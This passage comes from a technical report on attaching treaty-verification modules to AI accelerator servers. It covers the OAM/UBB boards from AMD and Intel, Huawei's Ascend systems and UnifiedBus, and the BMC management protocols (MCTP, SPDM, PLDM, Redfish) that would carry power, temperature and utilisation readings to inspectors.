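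OAM 2.0 includes a wiring plan that would give a verifier easier access to the data. Each accelerator's links run to eight separate expansion modules, where switch chips pass data between accelerators. A verifier could watch all of this traffic from the eight modules, but AMD and Intel chose direct links between accelerators for their boards.

### UBB 2.0 and HGX

The formats have become much more similar one level up, at the edge of the baseboard. According to the hardware reseller ServerMonkey, the chassis of Dell's PowerEdge XE9680 server can hold eight Gaudi 3 modules on Intel's board and also supports the MI300X and NVIDIA's H100 and H200. Customers cannot mix these accelerators on one baseboard, but the server maker can swap the whole baseboard.

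OCP planned this similarity. Norton and Ober expected UBB 2.0 to include everything in the HGX specification and add more. Server makers could then reuse one chassis, with the same space, power delivery, host links and management interfaces, for accelerators from several companies. OCP's working group contributed UBB 2.0 in 2023.

AMD's MI350X board, which complies with UBB 2.0, is almost exactly the same size as NVIDIA's HGX board for the H100. AMD gives its board's dimensions as 417 × 553 mm, and the HGX board measures 416 × 553 mm. Older UBB boards measured about 424 × 533 mm, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)*, so UBB 2.0 brought the dimensions closer to those of NVIDIA's board.

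The host links match as well. AMD describes the connectors on its MI300X board as standard HGX host connectors, and each accelerator has a PCIe 5.0 x16 link, as on the HGX H100. ServeTheHome's *This is a Fun AMD Instinct MI325X 8-GPU Baseboard Feature* also finds the AMD assembly roughly similar to NVIDIA's, apart from the NVLink switches. HGX controls those switches over an extra PCIe link that AMD's and Intel's boards do not need.

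| Feature | NVIDIA HGX H100 | AMD MI300X board | Intel Gaudi 3 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 SXM modules | 8 OAM modules | 8 OAM modules |
| Maximum power per accelerator | 700 W | 750 W | 900 W |
| Host link per accelerator | PCIe 5.0 x16 | PCIe 5.0 x16 | PCIe 5.0 x16 |
| Links between accelerators | NVLink, through four switches | Infinity Fabric, direct | Ethernet, direct |
| Speed of those links per accelerator | 900 GB/s | 896 GB/s | 1,050 GB/s |
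| Route to other servers | PCIe host connectors | PCIe host connectors | Ethernet ports on the baseboard |

The specified supply voltages are compatible, since HGX accepts 40.0–59.5 volts and high-power OAM modules accept 44–59.5 volts. Total power differs more. Eight Gaudi 3 modules can draw 7,200 watts, which is above the 6,860-watt limit of the whole HGX H100 board. A chassis for all three makers' boards has to meet the highest power and cooling requirements among them.

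The match is weakest, or at least hardest to confirm, in management. AMD's data sheet does not list equivalents of the HGX management links for its own board. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* shows that AMD puts its controller on a small card at the end of the board furthest from the host connectors. Many UBB-type boards have their own controller, and Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *OCP Summit 2025 Compute Module Aggregation*, warn that servers with mixed hardware will have compatibility problems if the main controller does not combine the readings properly. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* found that different makers' management interfaces had little in common before there were any common rules.

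### A device at the edge of the UBB

A verification module at this edge could use the same PCIe circuits for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel baseboards, and would not need to support NVLink or Infinity Fabric. As with HGX, its mechanical fit would depend on the server maker's chassis and cabling, but a version for the XE9680 might work with all three companies' baseboards. This edge is the most promising place close to the accelerator for a common design.

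As on HGX, the boards have ample power for a verification module, but the module would need its own converter from the main supply, because OAM's 3.3-volt supply is at the sockets and may not reach the edge of the board. A current sensor at the edge could measure the baseboard's total consumption, but the total would not show whether one accelerator was busy or eight were partly idle.

A verification module that monitors only the host link would miss most of the data entering and leaving an accelerator. The host link provides an eighth of an MI300X's external bandwidth. Its share falls to about a tenth in the newer MI355X, because AMD raised the speed of the links between accelerators to 160 gigabytes a second each (AMD, 2025). Gaudi 3 has a similar split, with 1,200 gigabytes a second for its Ethernet ports and 128 for the host link (Intel, 2025).

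Gaudi 3 can also reach other servers without using the PCIe connectors, which the accelerators on an HGX H100 board cannot do. On Intel's board, 24 of the Ethernet ports lead out of the server through six network sockets on the baseboard. A verification module on the PCIe connectors would miss this traffic, which can reach 4.8 terabits per second in each direction. The same module in the same Dell chassis could therefore support a claim about the accelerators' outside traffic for the H100 but not for Gaudi 3. An inspector would need a second device on Intel's network sockets, which at least use standard Ethernet.

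A verification module that relied on the management signals would depend on the maker's controller. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) reports three flaws in the controller for the MI300X, one of high severity. At least one requires privileged access, which the operator of a data centre already has. The flaws could crash the controller or corrupt data. AMD can fix such flaws, but a verifier would have to check that the operator had installed the fix and had not gone back to an older version. OAM requires modules to block such downgrades of their own firmware, but this requirement does not necessarily cover a controller elsewhere on the baseboard.

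As on an HGX board, an operator could unplug the edge device or run a cable around it. Public specifications do not prevent this, but they let both parties to a treaty examine the design and build test equipment without relying on NVIDIA.

### Chinese modules and the move to racks

Chinese companies have taken part in OAM since Baidu helped write the first version. The server makers H3C and Inspur contributed to version 2.0, and ServeTheHome's *Inspur OAM UBB Sets New Accelerator Platform Standard* (2019) reported on an Inspur baseboard in the format's first year. Chinese accelerators in the format include Biren's BR100, Enflame's CloudBlazer T21 and the modules on the R480-X8 board from Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company. A device for OAM sockets could therefore be useful in both countries, although NVIDIA's SXM modules and Huawei's own boards would need a different one. Each Chinese product's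 OAM version, protocols and optional pins would still need checking.

The format's future is less certain. In August 2024 the leaders of OCP's working group noted a clear drop in activity. In a message preserved on the Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023) page, they explained that new designs need more power than OAM and UBB provide, and that makers now plan whole racks, often for one large customer. Each customer's wishes lead to different wiring, which makes a common standard harder to agree on. The group called for a new roadmap and saw the trend towards custom designs as contrary to what its community wanted.

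AMD's MI350X and MI355X, launched in June 2025, still use eight OAM modules on UBB 2.0. At the same launch, AMD previewed Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators spread over trays of four, with no eight-module baseboard. Intel announced in January 2025 that it would not sell its next planned accelerator, Falcon Shores, and would concentrate on a rack-scale successor, Jaguar Shores. A verification module for the UBB edge would suit the many eight-accelerator servers already in use, but AMD's and Intel's largest new systems may not have that edge.

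## Huawei's Ascend modules, boards and cabinets

A device meant for both sides of a US-China agreement would also have to work with Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which the company calls neural processing units (NPUs). Huawei publishes user guides and specification sheets for its Ascend machines, and in 2025 it released a specification of the protocol that connects its newest chips. It appears not to have published the module pin assignments or board schematics that an outsider would need to build an interposer.

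### Cards and eight-accelerator servers

The simplest Ascend product is an expansion card. Huawei's *Atlas 300T Pro Training Card User Guide (Model 9000) 06* describes a full-length, two-slot card with one Ascend 910 chip. The card gets its power from an ordinary PCIe server. TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, puts a complete Ascend 910 card at 350 watts. A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, so most of the power has to come through a cable, and an inspector could clamp a current probe around that cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with their H200. Huawei still makes such cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) covers one with the newer Ascend 950PR chip. Huawei (2025) says customers can link up to four of these newer cards directly.

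Huawei's Atlas 800 training servers use modules instead. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* page for model 9000 lists eight Ascend processors and four Huawei Kunpeng 920 host processors. Model 9010 has two Intel host processors. According to TechInsights, each Ascend 910 has 24 lanes of PCIe 4.0, two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports, and three ports for HCCS, Huawei's proprietary link between accelerators. Three ports can connect a chip to three others, so the eight modules probably form two groups of four. HCCS traffic stays inside the server, but the server also has eight external Ethernet ports, enough for one per accelerator.

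The next generation, A2, connected accelerators in larger groups. Huawei's *Atlas 200T A2 Box16/Atlas 200I A2 Box16 Heterogeneous Subrack* describes a unit with 16 accelerators in two groups of eight, with no HCCS link between the groups. If Huawei sells this subrack to companies that add their own host, its outer connectors would be the closest Ascend equivalent to the edge of an HGX baseboard, and the integration guide for those companies would be the document to request.

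### The A3 generation and CloudMatrix 384

The Ascend 910C, used in the A3 generation, has two dies in one package. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these machines, reports that each die has 64 gigabytes of memory and calls the link between the dies SIO. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* documentation describes a "HiAM module" in which SIO connects two Ascend processors, so a HiAM module probably carries one 910C package. Each server has eight HiAM modules. Huawei's *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD* page lists the same number for three other products. A verification device built for the HiAM socket might therefore fit several machines, if Huawei uses the same socket in all of them.

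The two-die package also makes it unclear what counts as one accelerator. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, count 384 NPUs in the system. *IndexServe* (2026) counts 768 because it treats each die as an NPU. An agreement that capped the number of accelerators, or required one verification module for each, would have to specify whether it counted packages or dies. The figures here follow Zuo and colleagues.

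*Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, treats CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD as the same system. CloudMatrix 384 has 48 server nodes in 12 compute racks, plus four racks of switches. Each node contains eight NPUs, four Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. All 12 processors connect to the switch chips through UnifiedBus (UB), Huawei's new interconnect, and the switch chips connect the node to the other racks. A second network, which only the NPUs use, carries data to other CloudMatrix systems over Ethernet. A third network connects the node to storage, management systems and the rest of the data centre through Qingtian, a network card with its own processor.

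This layout has no equivalent of the PCIe edge that looked most promising on HGX and UBB boards. The host's instructions travel over UB and through switch chips on the node, so a PCIe-only device could not record them.

### The Atlas 950 cabinet

The Atlas 950 is Huawei's newer rack-scale system. According to Huawei's *Product Features* page, one cabinet holds 64 Ascend 950DT accelerators and 16 host processors and is 2,250 mm high, 600 mm wide and 1,400 mm deep. The page does not give the number of accelerators per board. Huawei offers partners "NPU modules" and blade servers as separate products, which suggests that the accelerators still sit on some kind of module, but only a board drawing or service manual would confirm this.

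Huawei (2025) describes an "orthogonal" design that makes its electrical links without cables. In such designs, boards at right angles to each other usually plug together directly. The cooling connectors also engage without hand-attached hoses. Both features make maintenance easier, but the design leaves no internal cable to tap, and even a thin device between two boards would misalign them.

| System | Accelerators | Host processors | Power input | Approximate maximum power | Cooling |
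|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 800, model 9000 | 8 per server | 4 Kunpeng | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC | 5.6 kW | Air or liquid |
| Atlas 800, model 9010 | 8 per server | 2 Intel | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC | 5.6 kW | Air |
| Atlas 900 PoD | 64 per cabinet | 32 Kunpeng | 200–240 V AC or 240 V DC | 43 kW | Liquid |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 8 per node, 32 per compute rack | 4 Kunpeng per node | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
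| Atlas 950 | 64 per cabinet | 16 per cabinet | 380 V AC, or 240 or 336 V DC | 100 kW | Liquid and air |

The figures for the older cabinet come from Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* page. The cabinet has the same processors as eight Atlas 800 servers and similar total power, so it probably contains eight similar nodes. Huawei's user guide for the Atlas 900 A3 server should have the missing entries for CloudMatrix 384.

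### Whether any Ascend module follows OAM

There is no good evidence that any Ascend module follows the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) standard. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an entry in a third-party hardware database, labels the Ascend 910B "OAM" but cites no drawing or Huawei document. The label may only mean that the 910B is a flat module rather than an expansion card. Huawei's A3 documentation uses the name HiAM and does not mention OAM. Huawei does use OCP formats elsewhere, such as the standard OCP network card listed on its *Atlas 800 Training Server* page for model 9010.

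Anyone with an Ascend module could test the claim by measuring the module's width and the distance between its connectors with a ruler, then comparing them to OCP's published figures. A module with different dimensions is not OAM. Even if the dimensions match, the pins may carry different signals, and an engineer would need Huawei's interface specification for the module to check.

Until such a document appears, Ascend needs its own interposer design, separate from those for SXM and OAM, and perhaps a different one for each Ascend generation. China could agree to have Huawei provide the drawings, but foreign experts would still want to check them against real modules.

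### iBMC and openUBMC

Huawei calls its BMC the iBMC. According to OpenStack's *Huawei iBMC Driver*, a specification for cloud software that manages servers, software can reach the iBMC through IPMI, an older management protocol, or a web-style interface. The specification covers two ordinary Huawei servers, the 2288H V5 and CH121 V5. An engineer would need the iBMC interface reference for a particular Atlas model to find out which accelerator readings the server provides and how often it updates them.

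The chip inside the controller is also uncertain. openUBMC, Huawei's open-source project for management controllers, published a tutorial in August 2025 on adding I2C sensors to a development board for the Hi3093 chip. This makes the Hi3093 a plausible candidate for Ascend servers, but a development board is weak evidence of what Huawei installs in its products. A parts list for the server would settle the question, as would opening a server and reading the chip's markings.

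Huawei opened the openUBMC code on 19 September 2024, according to Shenzhou Kuntai (2024), a server maker that planned to build its own controller software from it. openUBMC uses the Mulan licence, a Chinese open-source licence. Huawei's Kunpeng division supplies the controller's operating system and basic framework as matching releases with open interfaces. It is not entirely clear from this description whether outsiders can read the source code of those two parts.

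openUBMC could make a verification module easier to add. The project is developing a standard for the interfaces between the management controller and other hardware. Components that follow Huawei's Tianchi scheme are meant to configure themselves, and engineers can adapt others through configuration files. A verification module could register as one more component on an I2C bus, so engineers would not have to rewrite the controller's software. Foreign experts could also study much of that software before an agreement took effect, which they cannot do with a closed-source controller.

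An inspector cannot tell from open code which version a given server runs, though. Server makers can build their own versions, and an operator could make one that reports false readings. Shenzhou Kuntai describes Huawei's controller as having a silicon root of trust, a fixed circuit that starts the checks on the rest of the system. As with OAM's firmware checks, this gives a foreign inspector little assurance if the circuit accepts any code that Huawei or the server maker has signed.

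Another weakness of the accelerators' readings is that an operator can change the firmware that produces them without opening the server. According to Huawei Cloud's *Upgrading the Ascend NPU Firmware*, an administrator updates the accelerators in an Atlas 800 by logging in to the host with full privileges, copying a file to it and running the file. It is unclear whether the chip rejects unsigned or older firmware, and Huawei's security documentation for the Ascend 910 would be the place to check.

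### What Huawei has published about UnifiedBus

Huawei wants one protocol, UB, to replace the many that a data centre uses today. *UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), a conference presentation by the chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, lists PCIe, NVLink and TCP/IP (the basic protocols of the internet) among those UB would cover. Any UB port can connect to a processor, an accelerator, memory or storage without translation between protocols. In *UB-Mesh* (2025), the research design behind this presentation, each NPU has 72 UB lanes, and the same links carry traffic from the host and from other NPUs.

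A device on those links could in principle record both the instructions an accelerator receives and the data it exchanges with its peers, which a device at the edge of an HGX board cannot do. But it would have to handle much more data. An Atlas 950 accelerator exchanges up to 1.68 terabytes a second over UB. At Petrie and Aarne's 75 operations per byte, encrypting and authenticating this traffic would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 14% of the accelerator's peak at 8-bit precision, compared with 3% for NVLink traffic on an H100.

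A verification module could instead join the UB network. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains that any NPU in the system can read or write the memory of any other. A module with the same rights could take the random memory snapshots that Petrie and Aarne propose, and could cover hundreds of accelerators from one port. It would need permission, because UB uses access tokens and checks which regions of memory a device may use. The operator's software would presumably control that permission. The reply to each read would also come from Huawei's chip, so a state that distrusts the chip might not believe the snapshot.

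Huawei has published much of what an engineer would need. Its 2025 specification extends from the physical layer (the signals on the wire) to the commands that software uses. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) has a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. UnifiedBus is called Lingqu in Chinese. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification* (2026) reports that a revision of 30 May 2026 added support for other companies' accelerators and electrical limits for links of 112 and 224 gigabits a second. An engineer would have to check the revised specification itself to see whether those limits are complete enough to design a transceiver.

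An outsider, Li (2026), implemented the protocol's transport and transaction layers from its public text in *OpenURMA*. These layers deliver packets reliably and turn them into memory reads and writes. The design uses about 14% of the logic on an Alveo U50, a programmable card. In simulation, it fetched 64 bytes from another machine in about 500 nanoseconds, against 2,186 for a comparable design based on an existing protocol. The OpenURMA design's small size suggests that the logic for a UB port would fit in a verification module.

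Li did not implement the physical layer, and none of the three test set-ups includes an Ascend chip. Huawei's implementation in the Ascend 950 is closed, so Li's results don't show whether a real Atlas 950 would accept the device. Compatibility with older machines is even less certain. Zuo and colleagues describe the UB network in CloudMatrix 384 as a precursor of the later design, so a device built to the 2025 specification may not work there. Huawei (2025) reported shipping more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems that year, so an incompatibility could exclude a large installed base.

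The public documents would therefore let an outsider design most of a UB device, but not install it. Installing it would also require the connector drawings and pin list for the particular board, the signal loss its links can tolerate, and the procedure for admitting a new device to the system. In 2025, Huawei announced that it was opening its NPU modules and boards to partners who want to build products around them. Those partners must receive some of this information, and the technical package Huawei gives them would show how much.

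### Attaching a module to an Ascend server

An Atlas 800 has room for a verification module on an expansion card. Huawei (2021) lists up to two PCIe 4.0 slots for model 9000, and model 9010 has up to six PCIe 3.0 slots. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server User Guide (Model 9010) 17* lists the model 9010 slots for a server with all its accelerators installed, and the first slot accepts a full-size card. The expansion slot chapter in each A3 server's user guide would show whether that server also has room.

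Power should be sufficient while the server is on. Model 9010 has four 3-kilowatt power supplies, and any two are meant to be enough to run the server. Two supplies provide 6 kilowatts, 400 watts more than the server's stated maximum of 5.6 kilowatts.

A card in one of these slots connects to the host, so it would not capture traffic between the host and the accelerators, or among the accelerators over HCCS. The eight Ethernet ports are a better place to monitor traffic to other servers, because they use a standard protocol and are accessible from outside. As with Intel's Gaudi 3, an inspector would need a second device at those ports. Temperature and power readings would have to come through the iBMC or the host's software, and the operator could falsify readings from either.

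The operator could also pull the card out. An inspector could seal the chassis, and the maintenance manual would show which repairs break the seal.

### Attaching a module to an Ascend cabinet

A full CloudMatrix 384 has no spare port in its switch racks, because each second-level switch chip has 48 ports and each of the system's 48 nodes uses one port on every chip. To connect a verification module to the UB network at that level, the operator would have to replace a node with it or run a smaller system.

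The Qingtian card is a more practical place for the module. It resembles the BlueField-4 board in a Vera Rubin tray, and it runs the software that allocates accelerators to jobs. A module there could support claims about which accelerators a customer used and how much data came in from storage. It would miss the UB traffic among accelerators and the separate Ethernet network between systems. Whether a third-party card could physically replace Qingtian depends on Qingtian's slot and connector, which the node's service manual should describe.

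For the Atlas 950, Huawei lists "PCIe 5.0 x 4 x 8", which could mean eight links of four lanes or four links of eight. Either would be fast enough for a verification module that reads sensors and signs records, if the links lead to free slots rather than the cabinet's own drives and network cards. The cabinet combines liquid and air cooling, so a small module might not need the cold plate it would need in Vera Rubin. A 10-watt module would add 0.01% to a cabinet's power consumption, but the specification gives only the supply to the cabinet, not the voltage inside it. A power sensor on that supply would measure 64 accelerators and 16 host processors together.

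Optical fibre connects the Atlas 950 cabinets to one another, and these links are easier to tap than the boards inside. But Liao warns that a link failure lasting more than 100 milliseconds can crash a chip that is waiting for data from remote memory. Huawei therefore provides backup paths, and an inspector could use them to install equipment on one path at a time.

Fitting a verification module to each cabinet would take far fewer devices than fitting an interposer to each accelerator. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes a full system of 8,192 accelerators in 128 compute cabinets, although Huawei's product page now gives a maximum of 1,024 accelerators. The system Techzine describes would need 128 modules or 8,192 interposers.

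Tampering is a greater concern with Huawei's systems than with most NVIDIA systems because Huawei designs the accelerators, switches, Qingtian card and management controller, and Huawei Cloud also operates CloudMatrix systems for customers. In an American data centre, NVIDIA and the operator are usually separate companies, so an inspector can check one company's records against the other's. Where Huawei is the operator, an inspector cannot check its hardware's readings this way, so a module that relies on them would need at least one sensor of its own.

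## Baseboard management controllers and the protocols they speak

A verification module that stays off the data path would get most of its readings from the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), whichever company made the accelerators. BMCs vary far less than accelerator boards because much of the industry has settled on a few protocols for them. One module could therefore read many kinds of server without new connectors. But each reading starts in the chipmaker's firmware and passes through a controller that the operator runs.

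### The two controllers

Besides switching a server on and off and monitoring its sensors, a BMC can keep an inventory of parts, log faults and limit the GPUs' power draw. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists these functions for DGX systems, the servers NVIDIA sells under its own name. Operators need these functions to run thousands of servers remotely, so a verifier can expect to find a BMC in almost any AI server.

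A baseboard with eight accelerators usually has a second controller, the accelerator management controller (AMC). *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) explains that the AMC manages the baseboard and reports to the server's main controller over Redfish, a standard web-style interface. NVIDIA's version is the HMC. AMD's is the small card at the end of its baseboard, which apparently uses an ASPEED AST2600, a chip made for BMCs, according to ServeTheHome. A baseboard with its own controller is easier to fit into different companies' servers, but a verifier has to rely on two controllers for each reading.

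### How a temperature reading leaves the server

Suppose an inspector wants the temperature of one accelerator on such a baseboard.

1. A sensor on the accelerator module measures the temperature, and the module's firmware turns the signal into a number.
2. The AMC exchanges messages with the module over MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), which carries management messages between parts inside a server. MCTP can use several kinds of wiring, including I2C, USB and PCIe. DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI)* (2024), from the industry body that maintains these protocols, compares MCTP to TCP/IP on the internet.
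3. The AMC can first check that the module is genuine over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which carries certificates and signed measurements of firmware.
4. The temperature travels in the format of PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), which carries sensor values, control commands and firmware updates. The module supplies a description of each sensor, for instance that sensor 10 belongs to accelerator 1 and reports degrees Celsius. The AMC then only has to request the value of sensor 10.
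5. The AMC makes the value available over Redfish, and the BMC adds it to its own record of the whole server.
6. Monitoring software in the data centre sends the BMC a Redfish request and receives a short text reply. In an example from Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3*, the reply contains a reading of 39.0, the unit "Cel", and warning thresholds of 80 and 100 degrees.

By the time a reading reaches the inspector, it has passed through at least three pieces of firmware: the module's, the AMC's and the BMC's. Arm describes a similar route for its server processors, in which two small control processors handle each reading before it reaches the BMC.

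*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) sets out the sequence of MCTP, SPDM and PLDM messages for an expansion card, which communicates with the BMC directly. For a baseboard, it mostly specifies the AMC's outward interface, which leaves each maker some freedom in how the AMC reads its own modules. Urgent readings, such as the temperatures used to control the fans, can reach the BMC over MCTP and PLDM instead of Redfish.

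The simplest way for a verification module to use this chain is to send Redfish requests over the management network. It would need only a network port and an account on the BMC, and the same hardware would work with every maker's servers. But the module would receive only the data the BMC passed on.

A module could bypass the BMC by sending its requests directly to the AMC. Blocker and colleagues expect the AMC to offer Redfish over a network connection, but in a finished server that connection leads to the BMC, so the operator would have to give the module access to it.

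The module could also join the MCTP bus. MCTP allows devices to join a running system, but the BMC assigns every address on the bus and would have to accept the module. The module could not simply read the other devices' identity records. Each expansion card has a small memory chip that stores its maker, model and serial number, and Blocker and colleagues allow only one controller to access it because shared access makes the system less reliable. A newer draft of the specification keeps this rule, with a reviewer's comment asking why several devices could not read the chip.

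### What the OCP specification requires

In October 2023 Microsoft announced that it would work with AMD, Google, Meta and NVIDIA on common requirements for GPU management (Converge Digest, *OCP targets standard for GPU management*, 2023). Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* explains that cloud companies want common requirements so they can bring accelerators from several suppliers into their data centres faster. A verifier would also benefit from this uniformity, although verification was not its purpose.

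Version 0.5 of the resulting specification contains the detailed rules. *GPU & Accelerator Management* (2026) lists a version 0.9 among OCP's published contributions. The newest text is a draft of version 1.1, which Leung posted for review in *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*. Reviewers were still objecting to parts of it in 2026, and OCP had not adopted it by June. Neither Intel nor Huawei is among the five original backers, but Intel does take part, since Leung works there.

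The table gives the main rules of version 0.5, except that the row on baseboards follows the newer draft.

| Subject | Required | Optional or left to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard interface | Redfish | MCTP, for fast readings and security checks |
| Sensors on an expansion card | Temperature, power, voltage regulators and health, where the hardware has such sensors | Utilisation and other counters |
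| Frequency of sensor readings | Once a second | Anything faster |
| Identity record | Maker, product name, part number, serial number | Date of manufacture, product version |
| Security check | SPDM 1.1 or later, with fresh and signed firmware measurements | SPDM 1.2, which can install new certificates |
| Control | Reset; power limit for the whole card | Power limit for each chip on the card |

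Sampling once a second is enough for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, but it would probably be too slow to catch the brief power dips that helped Gargiulo and Kulp detect training disguised as inference.

The larger gap is utilisation, meaning how busy the chip is. Version 0.5 leaves performance counters to later versions and to messages that each maker defines. The draft of version 1.1 mentions counters only as an example of the readings a controller should be able to take every second. One reviewer called such a target useless unless it states exactly which readings it covers.

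Alongside the specification, the five companies have written a profile, a file that lists which Redfish entries a baseboard must, should or may provide. Sathappan and colleagues list 24 kinds of entry, including sensors, memory statistics, certificates and software inventory, but not ProcessorMetrics, where Intel reports the utilisation of Gaudi 3. In June 2026, OCP's *Manageability Profile Workstream* still showed the GPU profile as a draft, version 0.9.1, although the equivalent profile for Ethernet network cards was finished.

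A maker tests its product by running a program that compares its Redfish replies with the profile. An inspector could run the same program on a server to quickly find out which readings it offers. The program checks only that the required entries are present and correctly formatted, so a controller that reported a constant 300 watts for every accelerator could still pass.

### Which readings each maker offers

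The table shows where the readings are available, according to public documents. "Host software" means that a program on the server's ordinary processors collects the reading, so the BMC may not be involved.

| Reading | NVIDIA | AMD Instinct | Intel Gaudi 3 | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Redfish | Host software | Redfish | SNMP; host software |
| Temperature | Redfish | Host software | Redfish | SNMP; host software |
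| Utilisation | Redfish gives performance data, details unconfirmed | Host software | Redfish | Unconfirmed |
| Identity | Inventory through Redfish | Unique ID through host software | Serial number and unique ID through Redfish | Maker and model through Redfish, on an edge device |
| Firmware | Unconfirmed | List through host software | Versions and key status through Redfish | Unconfirmed |

Intel has published the fullest description. Besides the readings in the table, Gaudi 3 reports the clock speeds of its computing cores, the amount of memory in use, the speed of each of its 24 Ethernet ports, and counts of memory reads and writes over PCIe. Gaudi 3 could supply several inputs to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier through the management path, although the classifier would need retraining for Intel's chips. Intel's firmware entries are version numbers and key settings in ordinary text.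 They are weaker evidence than signed measurements because any controller along the way could change them.

NVIDIA's servers offer many readings, but NVIDIA publishes less about how it defines them. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes a power-management service that collects power and performance data from DGX servers over Redfish and can set power limits for individual GPUs, processors and memory. NVIDIA's Mission Control manual devotes 16 pages to the Redfish readings of one system, the DGX GB200. However, *Collateral References* identifies the management specification for NVIDIA's Hopper HGX boards and the catalogue of data-centre readings only by their numbers in NVIDIA's partner portal. An outsider with access to a server could see the names of its readings without necessarily learning how NVIDIA defines them.

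AMD documents a command-line tool that reports usage, power, clock speed, temperature and firmware, but the tool runs on the host, where the operator's software could alter the results. A Supermicro security bulletin shows that AMD's baseboard controller also accepts Redfish commands. AMD appears not to have published a list of its Redfish readings comparable to Intel's, so engineers would have to query a real board to find out which ones it provides.

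The best public evidence for Huawei comes from the openUBMC project. openUBMC's *compute* (2025) describes a component that handles the identity, live readings, logs and firmware upgrades of Ascend accelerators. openUBMC's *2.235.1.1.47.50.1 npuDescriptionEntry* lists the accelerator's power in watts and separate temperatures for its AI cores and its memory, all available over SNMP, an older monitoring protocol. openUBMC's *Product Classification Description and Precautions* names the Atlas 800 and Atlas 900 A3, which suggests, but does not prove, that they offer the same readings.

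Huawei Cloud's *Using Cloud Eye to Monitor NPU Resources of Lite Server* describes a separate program on the host that collects power, temperature, voltage and health. Huawei also has a Redfish entry for AI processors, but the example in its *Querying Processor Resource Information* is an Atlas 200I, a small device for use outside data centres. A verification module for Ascend servers should therefore support both SNMP and Redfish, which takes only modest extra software.

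The server maker also influences which readings are available. Lenovo's *GET* page for GPU environment readings lists them only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD processors. The same accelerator could therefore report its power through the BMC in one Lenovo server but not in another.

### Common formats with different meanings

Redfish standardizes the format of a reply, but two manufacturers can report different quantities in the same field. Gaudi 3 uses "BandwidthPercent" for the utilization of the whole accelerator, while Lenovo's *GET* page for processor metrics defines it as the percentage of the processor's bandwidth in use. A chip can be busy with calculations while moving little data, so a reading of 20% could mean a nearly idle accelerator on Gaudi 3 but a fully occupied processor under Lenovo's definition.

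Units can be wrong in the same way. In Intel's example for Gaudi 3's memory, a field called "CapacityMiB" contains 131,072,000,000. A mebibyte (MiB) is about a million bytes, so a program that read the value in the named unit would calculate about 137 petabytes of memory for the accelerator. The example also gives 672,000,000 for memory in use and 130,400,000,000 for free memory, which add up to exactly the capacity figure. The capacity is evidently 131 gigabytes, expressed in bytes. This may be only a mistake in the documentation, but software written from the documentation would repeat it.

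Below Redfish, the OCP specification gives makers a shared format for their own messages, with the same kind of header followed by contents that the maker defines. Google's published BMC code contains NVIDIA messages of this type, in which property 17 is a device's maximum power limit and property 32 is its slot number in the rack. Another company could use the same header and give property 17 a different meaning. Blocker and colleagues accept that such private messages are unavoidable until the common standards cover more readings.

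The structure of the record also varies by vendor. In *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, Raineri and Ramachandran (2025) show one vendor listing a server's GPUs next to its ordinary processors and another listing them under a separate system for the baseboard. They ask which version is correct and point to DMTF guidance on how a BMC should merge the two sets of entries. Merging may require the BMC to change addresses and links, so an inspector could not treat every difference between the AMC's record and the BMC's as a sign of tampering.

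A single maker's products can differ too. Another page of NVIDIA's *Redfish API* guide shows that NVIDIA's power-management service sets GPU power limits through one part of Redfish on H100 systems and a different part on B200 systems. The standard also changes, and one quarterly release in 2025 updated 41 of its data definitions (DMTF, 2025).

Timing could cause a subtler error, because the OCP rule sets how often a controller should be able to take a reading but not the period over which the sensor averages. Suppose an accelerator alternates between 400 and 800 watts every half second. A sensor that averages over a second would report a steady 600 watts, whereas one that takes instant samples would report 400 or 800. A classifier trained on readings from one type of sensor might fail on readings from the other, even though both makers follow the rule.

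A verification module would therefore need a separate dictionary for each accelerator, server model and firmware version. Software can handle most of this, and a signed update could add new entries. An inspector could check the dictionaries by running a known workload on one server of each model and comparing the server's readings with those of independent instruments.

### False readings and honest firmware

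False readings from altered BMC firmware would arrive in the right format and at the right rate, and the inspector's account would work normally. A verification module could detect crude fakes, such as a temperature that stays flat while power rises, but probably not a replay of genuine readings.

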